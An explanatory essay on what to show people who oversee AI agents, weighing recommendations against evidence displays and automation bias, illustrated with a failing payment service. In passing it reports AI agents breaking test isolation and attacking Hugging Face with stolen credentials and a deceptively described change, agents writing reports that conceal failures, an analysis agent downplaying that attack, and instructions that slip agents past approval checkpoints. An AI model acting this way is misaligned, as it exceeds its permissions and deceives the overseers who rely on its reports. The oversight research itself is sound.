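# Recommendations or raw data: what to show the people who oversee AI agents, and the risk of automation bias

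## What the overseer of an AI agent can be shown

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a company's payment software. Agents make mistakes, and because they can act, a mistake can delete a file or move money before anyone notices. The usual safeguard is an overseer, a person with the authority to approve, correct or stop what the agent does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

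Designers can show the overseer of an AI agent the underlying records, a machine's reading of them, or a finished proposal that the overseer can approve with a click. A proposal saves time and usually improves routine decisions, but people also go along with it when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The strength of this bias varies with the task and the interface, so it matters what designers put on the overseer's screen.

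### A failing payment service

Suppose that at 14:05 an online shop's payment service starts returning errors for one card payment in five. Developers had installed release 48 of the service at 13:50. The shop runs an operations agent, an AI agent with access to the monitoring tools and the system that installs new software. The agent's overseer is the engineer on call, who is also doing other work. The obvious remedy is a rollback, reinstalling the previous version, release 47.

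Release 48 may contain a fault, in which case rolling it back would stop the errors. But the timing may be a coincidence. A security certificate the shop needs to connect to one bank expired at about the same time, and every failing payment goes through that bank. If the certificate is the cause, a rollback would leave the errors in place and bring back a bug, fixed in release 48, that charged some customers twice.

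Oversight is at least part of the engineer's job in this example. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer of an agent is often just its user, who must grant permissions, judge the agent's steps and foresee their consequences while trying to get something done.

### Four stages, and levels within them

What the agent could put in front of the engineer fits a scheme that human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, drew up long before there were AI agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A hospital system, for instance, might pick up abnormal readings from a patient, infer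 an illness from them, propose a drug and run the pump that delivers it. For the payment service the stages come out like this:

| What the engineer gets | Content | Latest stage the machine carries out | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Error logs, response times, the list of recent releases | Information acquisition | Payments keep failing |
| Diagnosis | "Release 48 is causing the payment errors" | Information analysis | Payments keep failing |
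| Recommendation | "Roll back to release 47", with buttons to approve or reject | Decision selection | Payments keep failing |
| Veto notice | "Rollback to release 47 starts in five minutes", with a button to stop it | Action implementation | The rollback runs |

Older papers call a diagnosis a status display and a recommendation a command display. The last two rows fit the stages only loosely. The agent performs the rollback itself once the engineer presses approve, so a recommendation with buttons already includes some automated implementation. In practice, the two rows differ in what happens when the engineer doesn't respond. If she is in a meeting when a recommendation arrives, the service stays broken, whereas with a veto notice her silence counts as agreement to a rollback she never saw.

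Each stage also has levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the analysis stage, the agent might list four possible causes, rank them, or name only one. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction files that developers give to agents, repeats the usual levels for choosing an action: the system suggests an action, acts unless a person vetoes it, or acts and informs the person afterwards. Commercial products have their own levels. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both confirmation of the proposed action and a "return of control", which lets the person change the parameters or add context before anything runs. With return of control, the engineer could roll back the service for one region only and watch what happens.

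Raw data here means logs, readings, files and messages as the systems recorded them, with no machine interpretation. Showing it still involves some automation, because software selects which of it reaches the engineer. If the monitoring tool forwards the payment service's logs but not the bank's replies, she may never find the certificate, however carefully she reads.

Researchers combine stages and levels into a single ranking, the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if, other things being equal, it works at a higher level within a stage, reaches a later stage, or both. Raw data, diagnosis, recommendation and veto notice are therefore in ascending order. The ranking does not measure the distance between steps, and it cannot order some pairs of systems. For example, one agent might name a single cause with full confidence and propose nothing, while another analyses very little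 but offers three possible actions. The first agent does more, but at an earlier stage, so there is no rule for deciding which is more automated.

The scheme's predictive value is open to dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people running complex industrial processes, report that human-factors models have been of little use in forecasting how those people perform. They also accept another researcher's suggestion that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in real, complicated systems. The stages are still a good vocabulary for describing what a screen contains, but experiments have to establish whether a later stage makes people worse at catching errors.

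Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it, which designers of approval buttons easily miss. A recommendation changes an engineer's task from investigating raw data to judging someone else's conclusion. She may need much of the same evidence to judge it, but she has less reason to look for it.

The buttons may also give the overseer less control than they appear to. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent and its tools, from checkpoints that exist only because a written instruction asks the agent to stop and check. Another instruction can remove the second kind, and can even get the agent past the first, for example by telling it to add a "force" option to a command. An approve button protects the payment service only if the rollback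 cannot start until the overseer presses it.

### The errors and their names

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong. For example, an agent recommends a rollback when the real problem is an expired certificate, and the engineer approves it, although a single query of the logs would have shown that all the failures involve the same bank. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, refunds have been failing since noon, but the agent watches only payments. The engineer gets no alert and does not look at the refund graph on her second monitor.

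Skitka's group measured both errors in 80 undergraduates using a simplified flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave directions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong direction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail but the other instruments could not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students who never had one, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Still, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because they gained more on the ordinary events than they lost on the twelve where the aid failed.

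The participants were students earning course credit, and they had gauges they could trust completely, unlike an engineer reading patchy logs. Still, the experiment shows most of the problem on a small scale and illustrates two useful measures. Reliability is the share of cases in which the machine's advice is right, which was 94% for the aid's directions. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer catches, which was about a third here. High reliability can hide a low detection rate for a long time, because an overseer who approves everything is right exactly as often as the machine.

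Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to let machine advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes users who rely too much on automated outputs and discount what contradicts them, and it includes both overlooking problems and following bad advice. The bias can be present even when the outcome is good, as when the engineer approves the rollback without looking at the logs and release 48 really is at fault.

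Over-reliance and under-reliance, by contrast, describe outcomes. Over-reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse in *Humans and Automation*, is accepting advice that one should reject. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that one should accept. For example, the release is faulty, but the engineer distrusts the agent after a bad week and looks for a different cause, so customers go another hour without being able to pay. A remedy that makes people more suspicious of all advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a study that reports only over-reliance omits one of the remedy's two effects.

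Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known fallibility warrants. If one in twenty of the agent's diagnoses has turned out wrong and the engineer has stopped opening the logs, she is complacent even in a week when every diagnosis is right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Most engineers on call work under these conditions.

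People may also rely too much on advice when checking it against the evidence takes a lot of time and effort. The engineer can see in a few seconds that the errors began fifteen minutes after the new release, but ruling out every other cause might take her half an hour, during which the shop loses sales. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from medicine and human factors and found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. The literature was fragmented, and few studies tested the effect statistically against a control group, so the finding is only a strong hint. If it holds, relieving the engineer of other work would not be enough, because checking the advice would still be laborious.

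### What the advice is about, and who wrote it

"Roll back to release 47" is advice about the world. It is right if a later release caused the errors and the rollback fixes them, and the engineer can test it against logs and release times. An agent, or a system that watches it, can also tell her "this action is safe to approve", which is a verdict on the agent's own conduct. To test that, she has to know which command the agent will run, whether anyone authorised it, what else it affects and whether she can reverse it. Either judgement can be right when the other is wrong. The rollback may fix the errors while the agent's command also empties the queue of unfinished payments. Or the command may be harmless, reversible and within the agent's permissions, but fail to fix the errors because an expired certificate caused them.

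Most interfaces for agents combine these two questions in a single approve button, and overseers can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the other. The distinction also limits what the older experiments can show. Skitka's aid reported on gauges and waypoints but took no action of its own, so the students never had to judge whether it had behaved properly.

It also matters whether the agent that would run the rollback wrote the message recommending it, or a separate system did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. An engineer who checks the agent's recommendation against the agent's own summary of the logs verifies very little. Outsiders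 can exploit such summaries too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to show human reviewers benign-looking summaries.

A second system that reads the logs itself and writes its own assessment removes the most direct form of this problem, but that assessment can still be wrong. If the two systems run on the same underlying model or receive the same incomplete logs, both may well wrongly identify release 48 as the cause, and the engineer will take their agreement as confirmation.

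### Three positions

One view is that overseers should get a recommendation because it saves time, spares them work that the machine does well, and improves most of their decisions. The approval prompts of coding agents already work this way. The agent proposes a command and the user approves or rejects it.

A rival view is that overseers should get the evidence, perhaps with a diagnosis or several competing explanations, and choose the action themselves. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) supports this view. It compares aids that make recommendations with aids that help people weigh hypotheses, and argues that recommendations change how much evidence people require before they say yes, even where overall performance looks the same. It also argues that expertise does not protect against this effect.

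The third position is that human approval is a weak safeguard whatever the screen contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says it is impossible by construction for a person to approve each action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task. Mitchell and colleagues add that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that users who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. They think current practice makes overseers worse, and they ask for interfaces, training and working routines that would support oversight.

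Much of this disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong diagnosis. If the two mislead people equally, withholding the recommendation gains little. Another is why people accept wrong advice. Easier checking would help an engineer who lacks the time to check, but would do less for one who no longer feels the need. Advocates of recommendations have to show when a person who receives one decides better than the person or the machine would alone, and advocates of better interfaces have to show that a redesign reduces over-reliance without losing the gains on routine cases. The older evidence comes mainly from tasks in aviation, process control and medicine, often with students as the operators. The aids in those tasks reported on an engine, a plant or a patient, whereas an AI agent often reports on its own steps and takes more of them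 than its overseer can read.

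## The case for giving overseers recommendations

People who favour recommendations argue that overseers have too little time to study the raw data. An engineer who could read every log and retrace every step might well judge a proposed rollback better than the agent that proposed it, but she has a few minutes, other duties and usually more than one agent to watch. Without a recommendation, they say, she would in practice look at the raw data hurriedly or not at all. They also doubt that a slow reading would go as well as people expect, because people are poor at weighing many pieces of evidence in their heads.

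### How much there is to review

Suppose the online shop now runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. If software sends 10% of these to a person and each review takes two minutes, every hour of operation creates 200 minutes of review work. The shop would need more than three full-time reviewers, even if none of them took a break.

The screen's design mostly affects the two minutes each review takes. If a recommendation with its main evidence beside it cut a review to 30 seconds, one person could clear each hour's queue in 50 minutes. If each review took half an hour, roughly the time needed to rule out every other cause of the payment errors, the shop would need 50 reviewers, one for each agent, and the agents would save no labour. The shop could instead send fewer actions for review. At two minutes each, one person can review 30 an hour, or 3% of the total,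 but software would then filter out the other 97% without anyone seeing them.

The calculation accounts for how long reviews take but not for their quality. A reviewer may need only 30 seconds because the evidence is well laid out or because she has stopped looking at it, and the queue shrinks equally fast in both cases.

Some teams already have more to review than they can manage. Security operations centres (SOCs) watch an organisation's computers for intrusions, mostly by working through alerts from monitoring software. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. At two minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 100 hours of work a day. If an unopened alert is a real intrusion, good raw data will not help, because nobody reads it.

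A more extreme case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need over 190 hours to look at them all. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece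 of text, often part of a word). Reading one million tokens at an ordinary pace takes around 50 hours.

The three investigators therefore handed most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents. This is a strong argument against simply giving overseers the records. The investigators also couldn't rely on reading a small sample closely, because the messages and fragments of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

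But the machine analysis was itself overwhelming, at well over a thousand pages, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. It also had gaps that its readers could not see. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. In another case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

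These failures support the common objection that recommendations hide whatever their author left out. An engineer who reads "Roll back to release 47" cannot tell whether the agent checked the bank's certificate and found it valid or never looked. Defenders can reply that raw data is also selected, and that a hurried person leaves things out too. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but the investigators did not have that time and deferred substantially to the agents. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

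The investigators needed a diagnosis of what had happened, and nobody asked the analysis agents what to do next. Their experience shows that people overseeing agents on this scale need machine analysis, but it does not show that they also need a proposed action. To justify recommendations, advocates have to argue that machines are better than people at drawing conclusions from evidence.

### Combining the evidence

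The psychologist Paul Meehl made a version of that argument in 1954. He compared two ways of predicting an outcome, such as how well a student will do, from the same information. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the information and makes a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines it. His review of the studies favoured the formula.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formula could be very crude. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes also tried giving every item the same weight. This requires first converting each item to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, so that test scores and grades are on a common scale. Suppose that applicants to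 graduate school average 650 on a test and 3.5 in grades, with standard deviations of 50 and 0.2. An applicant with a 750 and a 3.3 is two standard deviations above average on the test and one below on grades, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. An applicant with a 680 and a 3.7 gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and ranks higher.

Dawes applied this method to psychology students at the University of Oregon, using their test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. He then compared the predictions with ratings that the faculty gave the students later:

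| Who or what combined the information | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | .19 |
| Linear model with fitted weights | .38 |
| Linear model with equal weights | .48 |

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per item to do better. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain. None of the methods predicted well. A correlation of .48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in the ratings.

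Dawes thought that people, and experts especially, are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. His best illustration is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features they had coded did.

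Part of the reason seems to be that experts are inconsistent. Researchers have built linear models to predict a particular expert's judgments, then used those models in the expert's place. Such a model uses no information the expert lacks, but it applies the same weights every time. In one study of clinical psychologists, these models made better diagnoses than 26 of the 29 people they imitated. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their models (74% correct against 72%), but a reanalysis reversed that result. An on-call engineer might be inconsistent in the same way, giving the timing of a release a lot of weight on Monday and very little on Thursday.

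*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgement. The advantage is real but moderate. Depending on the analysis, formal methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

This research is good evidence against having an overseer judge a dozen cues by intuition alone. It is much weaker evidence about an overseer who reviews advice, because it compares people with formulas and doesn't test people who see the formula's answer. Such a person may overrule the formula when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Taken by themselves, the results would even favour letting the formula decide, and most people who want an approve button don't want to go that far.

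The comparison also holds only when the person and the formula use the same coded information. If the formula has no entry for expired certificates, an engineer who remembers that the bank's certificate was due for renewal has an advantage that no weighting can offset. Unlike a linear formula, an AI agent built on a language model can give different advice on the same logs when someone words the request differently, so it may lack the consistency that made the simple models work.

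### A ranked list with a human decision

Opp's *Human Oversight in Automated Systems* (2026) proposes a design that keeps the decision with a person. The system does the analysis and the ranking, and the operator works from a central screen that Opp calls an overseer interface. For the failing payment service, the steps could go like this:

1. The system collects the error logs, the list of releases, the bank's replies and the expiry dates of certificates, and organises them, for example by grouping the failed payments by bank.
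2. It works out possible actions and ranks them. Renewing the certificate comes first, because every failed payment went through one bank. Rolling back to release 47 comes second, because the errors began soon after release 48.
3. It shows the engineer the ranked options, with the evidence for each.
4. The engineer follows the top suggestion, modifies it or overrides it, using her own knowledge of the situation.

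A ranked list partly answers the objection about omissions. A single recommendation, such as "Roll back to release 47", leaves out the other candidates, whereas a list shows the runner-up and lets the engineer move it to the top. But the list can contain only options that follow from the data gathered in the first step. If the system never looks up the certificates, it ranks the rollback first and nothing lower on the list mentions the bank. A designer could reduce this risk by showing under the list which sources the system consulted and which it could not reach, so that the engineer at least knows where to look.

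The abstract of *Human Oversight in Automated Systems* reports no test of the design, so the case for it must come from other research, and Dawes's findings support it only in part. He would have left people to choose and code the evidence and had the machine combine it. Opp's system also collects and organises the evidence. In an arrangement closer to Dawes's, the shop's engineers would decide in advance which signs matter and which way each one points, and the system would read those signs and add them up. That could work well for incidents that recur every month, but the engineers would have no list of signs for a new kind of failure.

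### Triage in security operations centres

Security analysts already do a job much like overseeing many agents. In triage, they look at an alert, gather evidence from several tools and decide whether the activity is harmless or needs escalation. The most favourable figures on AI help with this work come from a study with a commercial connection, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It reports that analysts who used a Dropzone AI product in simulated scenarios finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy. The students in Skitka's study also did better overall with an aid on a simulated task, so a gain of this kind is plausible, but its size in live work is unknown.

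Not all vendors report good results. Elastic, which sells security software, tried AI triage in its own operations centre and found it right only about 60% of the time when the agents saw just the current alert and a limited set of records. Whether such advice is useful depends on how well the analysts would do alone and how many of the errors they would catch. Elastic's experience suggests that the first step in Opp's design, gathering evidence, can limit the quality of every later step.

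*ContextBuddy* (2025), a small user study, tested a more modest form of help, a system that pointed participants to the relevant features of an alert. Accuracy rose from 65.4% without help to 86.5% with it, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Another version, which gave guidance iteratively, did not improve accuracy. Because the successful version helped people find the evidence that mattered, the result supports showing evidence at least as much as it supports giving recommendations.

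Independent evidence from live work is harder to find and gives recommendations only qualified support. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in the operations centre of a large university, where they built an AI companion and studied how analysts used it on real tickets. They observed that triage depends on both formal procedures and local knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. Much of that knowledge may not be recorded in any log that an agent can read.

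*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from several operations centres. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the main nuisance in this work, but as the practitioners delegated more, they worried increasingly about missing real attacks because an analyst relied on the machine. These are opinions, and the practitioners may underrate the machine. The Oregon admissions committee presumably trusted its own judgement too, yet an unweighted sum of three numbers predicted the faculty's ratings better than the committee did.

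## The case for showing evidence and leaving the choice open

People who want overseers to choose for themselves usually still want a machine to gather, organise and interpret the information rather than show overseers raw logs, but they don't want it to recommend what to do. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks in its 2003 design standard for decision aids that supply "data for making judgments rather than commands that the user must execute".

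The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why raw data is not enough, because the operators had far too much of it and still lacked the facts they needed most. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes how a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. Hundreds of alarms went off in a short time, but the operators could not see that the valve was open, and no instrument showed the coolant level in the core. They settled on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the readings that contradicted them.

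### How choosing could protect against wrong advice

The argument starts from the claim that having to choose makes people build an understanding of the situation. To decide between a rollback and a new certificate, the engineer has to find out which payments are failing, what changed beforehand and what each action would do. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The FAA standard states that users cannot sustain it passively, and warns that they may respond more slowly in an emergency if they are less actively involved.

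Knowing the situation also helps her notice wrong advice. If she has seen that payments through every other bank are succeeding on release 48, a proposal to roll it back will look odd. She will also realise sooner if a rollback has not worked.

Finally, overseers who are given a decision to approve, rather than a choice to make, can lose their understanding of the situation. An engineer who receives "Roll back to release 47" can approve it because it sounds reasonable, without looking any further.

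This last step is the most doubtful, because a conscientious reviewer could look up the same facts and reach the same understanding. Advocates therefore have to show that choosing helps people in a way that reviewing does not. An experiment with pilots in icing conditions and a pooled analysis of similar studies give them some support. Some researchers cite a finding about memory to explain why choosing might matter.

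### The generation effect

People remember a word better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, demonstrated this in five experiments with students at the University of Toronto. In the first, 24 students worked through 100 cards. Half the students saw a word and the first letter of another, and used a rule to produce the second word. For example, given "rapid", "f" and the rule "synonym", they produced "fast". The other half read both words aloud. The students who had produced the second words later recognised more of them and were more confident about their answers.

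The cues almost always led to the intended word, so both groups had the same material. This ruled out the possibility that people produce words they find easy to remember. The effect held for synonyms, opposites and rhymes, and it made no difference whether students expected a test. It was sometimes modest, as in the fifth experiment, where students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

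Applying this to the engineer is a big step. The word a student produces corresponds to the action the engineer chooses, and the cue to the logs she bases her choice on. She needs to understand the logs well to catch wrong advice. In the third experiment, however, producing a word improved recognition of that word but not of the cue. The fifth experiment tested recall instead and found no reliable difference between the two kinds of word, so Slamecka and Graf left the question open. Later work on memory for surrounding details is also mixed. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When hook lets you remember the voice of book*, producing rhymes helped people remember the voice they had heard, but producing opposites did not.

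Hirshman and Bjork (1988) list several failures to find the effect. In one of these experiments, both groups also had to rate how closely the two words in each pair were related, and the advantage of producing the word disappeared. This result is more awkward for the argument because, by analogy, an engineer who has to assess how well the evidence fits a recommendation might learn as much as one who chooses the action herself.

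The students also rarely produced a wrong word, whereas an engineer can easily come up with a wrong explanation and may hold on to it because she thought of it herself. The generation effect makes it plausible that choosing helps engineers notice a bad rollback, but that is a different task from remembering words, where the effect was found.

### Making the system's constraints visible

Some designs support the engineer's choice without relying on this effect. One is ecological interface design, which came out of work on complex industrial systems such as nuclear plants. The designer identifies the relationships that hold when the system is working and draws them so that it is easy to see when one fails to hold. In a tank, for example, water that flows in must either flow out or raise the level.

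*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) builds on a distinction between three ways of controlling a system. People can rely on skill, making practised movements with little conscious thought. They can follow rules, recognising a familiar sign and giving the usual response. They can also reason from their knowledge of how the system works, which they need to do when a problem is new. An interface should support all three without forcing people to use a more demanding one than the task requires.

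*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) sets out three design principles, one for each way of working. Operators should be able to act directly on the display. Each visual cue should correspond consistently to a constraint in the system. The display should also connect the system's purpose to its functions and physical parts, so people can reason about a fault they have never seen.

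A designer could draw the online shop's payments as a stream that splits into five branches, one for each bank. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 payments a minute, divided equally among the banks. At 14:05 the engineer would see 200 payments a minute entering each branch and 200 leaving four of them, but none leaving the fifth. A bar beside each branch would show how long its security certificate remains valid, and the fifth bar would be empty.

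She could use skill to drag the blocked payments to another bank. She could follow the rule that an empty bar means the certificate needs renewing. If the certificate were valid, she could use knowledge to trace the branch through its connections and servers and find where the payments stop. She would also see that release 48 was processing 800 payments a minute without trouble, although no message on the screen mentions a cause.

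The same picture would help her after a mistake. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente argue that designers cannot eliminate human error through better training or a perfect interface, so interfaces should also help people recover. If the engineer rolled back the release anyway, the picture would show the fifth branch still delivering nothing, and she could reinstall release 48 before the older release had charged many customers twice.

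The main difficulty is that the designer has to know the constraints in advance. If nobody thinks of certificates, the display has no bar for them. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method across many fields and found that people had used it in different ways. Payments suit the method well because every payment must succeed, fail or wait. An agent that writes code or answers customers' emails has fewer such relationships, though a designer could still show its permissions, its spending limit and the files it may change.

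### Choosing under time pressure

Mary Cummings, who studies how people supervise automated systems, was concerned about automation bias, particularly when people have little time to explore a display before deciding. In 2004 she argued that automation should take over repetitive work while people keep an active part in decisions, especially where conditions change quickly and the machine's advice is not perfectly reliable.

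Cummings and her co-authors compare two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The first gives operators detailed information on what each missile can do and what each mission requires, and the software does only basic filtering. The second presents the information graphically, and a search algorithm narrows the possible assignments. In preliminary results, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display created too much work, but they felt that the graphical one left out details they needed to understand the problem fully.

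For the payment service, the detailed display would be a table of every bank, release and available action, with error rates, dependencies and side effects. The engineer could find the expired certificate in it, but perhaps not quickly. The graphical display would show only the feasible actions, such as a rollback, a certificate renewal and a switch to another bank. For each one, it would show how many payments should recover, how long that would take and which customers might be harmed. She could compare the actions in seconds, but she would not know why the software predicted that a rollback would restore the payments.

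A sensible compromise is to show the short graphical comparison and let her open the table behind any figure. Under the FAA standard, users should be able to see or retrieve the data from which an aid derives its information, so that they can verify it, and designers can keep less critical data available on request.

Even with a good display, one engineer can make considered choices for only a limited number of AI agents. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, at both a slow and a fast pace of work. The limit may well be different for AI agents.

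### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes that the machine should respond to the person's ideas. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the points for and against each option you raise. Miller thinks most AI advice resembles Bluster's, even when it comes with an explanation, because the explanation only supports the machine's own answer. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

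His example is a tool that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. The tool considers seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that seem likely, without choosing between them. When the doctor selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location and colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). She can do the same for the other diagnoses and compare any two. Miller suspects that people would fixate on the highest probability, so the tool could also withhold its probabilities.

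The evidence against an option matters most. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

For the failing payments, the engineer could raise each explanation in turn and see something like this:

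| Explanation she raises | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Release 48 is faulty | Errors began fifteen minutes after installation | Payments through other banks succeed on the same release |
| The bank's certificate expired | Every failed payment went through that bank, and the expiry time fits | None found; the bank has not confirmed the cause |

The engineer could then ask about actions, such as a rollback. The evidence against it would include the old bug that charged some customers twice. Miller's method does not specify how to weigh double charges against failed payments, so she would have to decide that herself.

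Opp's ranked list would show her much of the same evidence, but only after telling her which answer the machine preferred.

A system can also put a number on each piece of evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence, and report that their approach improved accuracy and lowered reliance on the AI, with slightly more under-reliance. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the measure to images of skin lesions. It compares how likely the evidence is if an explanation is true with how likely it is if the explanation is false:

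weight = log₂ [P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)]

Suppose that failures are confined to one bank in 80% of incidents with an expired certificate and in 5% of other incidents. The ratio is 16, so the pattern has a weight of +4, which supports an expired certificate as the explanation. If the same pattern occurs in 5% of incidents caused by a faulty release and in 40% of other incidents, the ratio is one eighth and the weight is −3, which counts against a faulty release.

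Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes that control over the options will keep them engaged, but expects the method to take more effort and be less popular than a simple answer. When he described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but an audience imagining a difficult decision may feel differently from an engineer with a queue of alerts. Miller recommends the method mainly for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) repeats the warning about effort and the condition about time.

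### Whether a diagnosis is already a conclusion

Critics can answer that this approach only moves the machine's influence to an earlier stage. Once the engineer believes "Release 48 is causing the payment errors", a rollback is the obvious response. The agent's selection of evidence can steer her just as strongly, for example if it never looks up the certificates. Miller's skin tool sets aside four of the seven diagnoses before the doctor begins, and the patient may have one of those four. Weights of evidence have the same problem, because someone has to estimate the percentages. This influence may even be harder to resist than a recommendation, since the engineer will feel that she reached the conclusion herself.

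Defenders have a good reply when the agent is recommending an action. A diagnosis is only a judgement about the cause, but a recommendation to roll back also includes a prediction of what the rollback will do and a view about which harms are acceptable. If the agent has the cause right but has not accounted for the double-charging bug, an engineer who makes the choice herself may remember it.

When the diagnosis is wrong, a single confident sentence gives the overseer almost no protection. She has a way to find the mistake if the screen shows several explanations with evidence against each, particularly if she can add her own. Under the FAA standard, designers should also make other information as prominent as the machine's, so that users can look for confirming and disconfirming evidence, and the system should indicate when data is missing.

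These measures won't help if the engineer never thinks of certificates and the system doesn't know they matter. They work best for people with enough experience to form their own explanations and enough time to test them. Even the FAA standard doesn't ban recommendations. Under the standard, aids should rank alternatives when there are several, and automation may go as far as suggesting a preferred action for uncertain and risky tasks.

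Time is the more serious constraint on overseeing AI agents. The shop could have the engineer spend ten minutes exploring the evidence for a rollback that affects every customer, but with 50 agents at work, it would need another way to handle nearly all the agents' other actions.

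## The case that human approval is a weak safeguard whatever is shown

Those who favour showing recommendations and those who favour showing evidence both count on the engineer to notice when the agent is wrong. Sceptics doubt that she will, whichever she is shown. They think the problem is the job itself, because she steps in rarely and at short notice, on work she no longer does herself.

### Hard cases without practice

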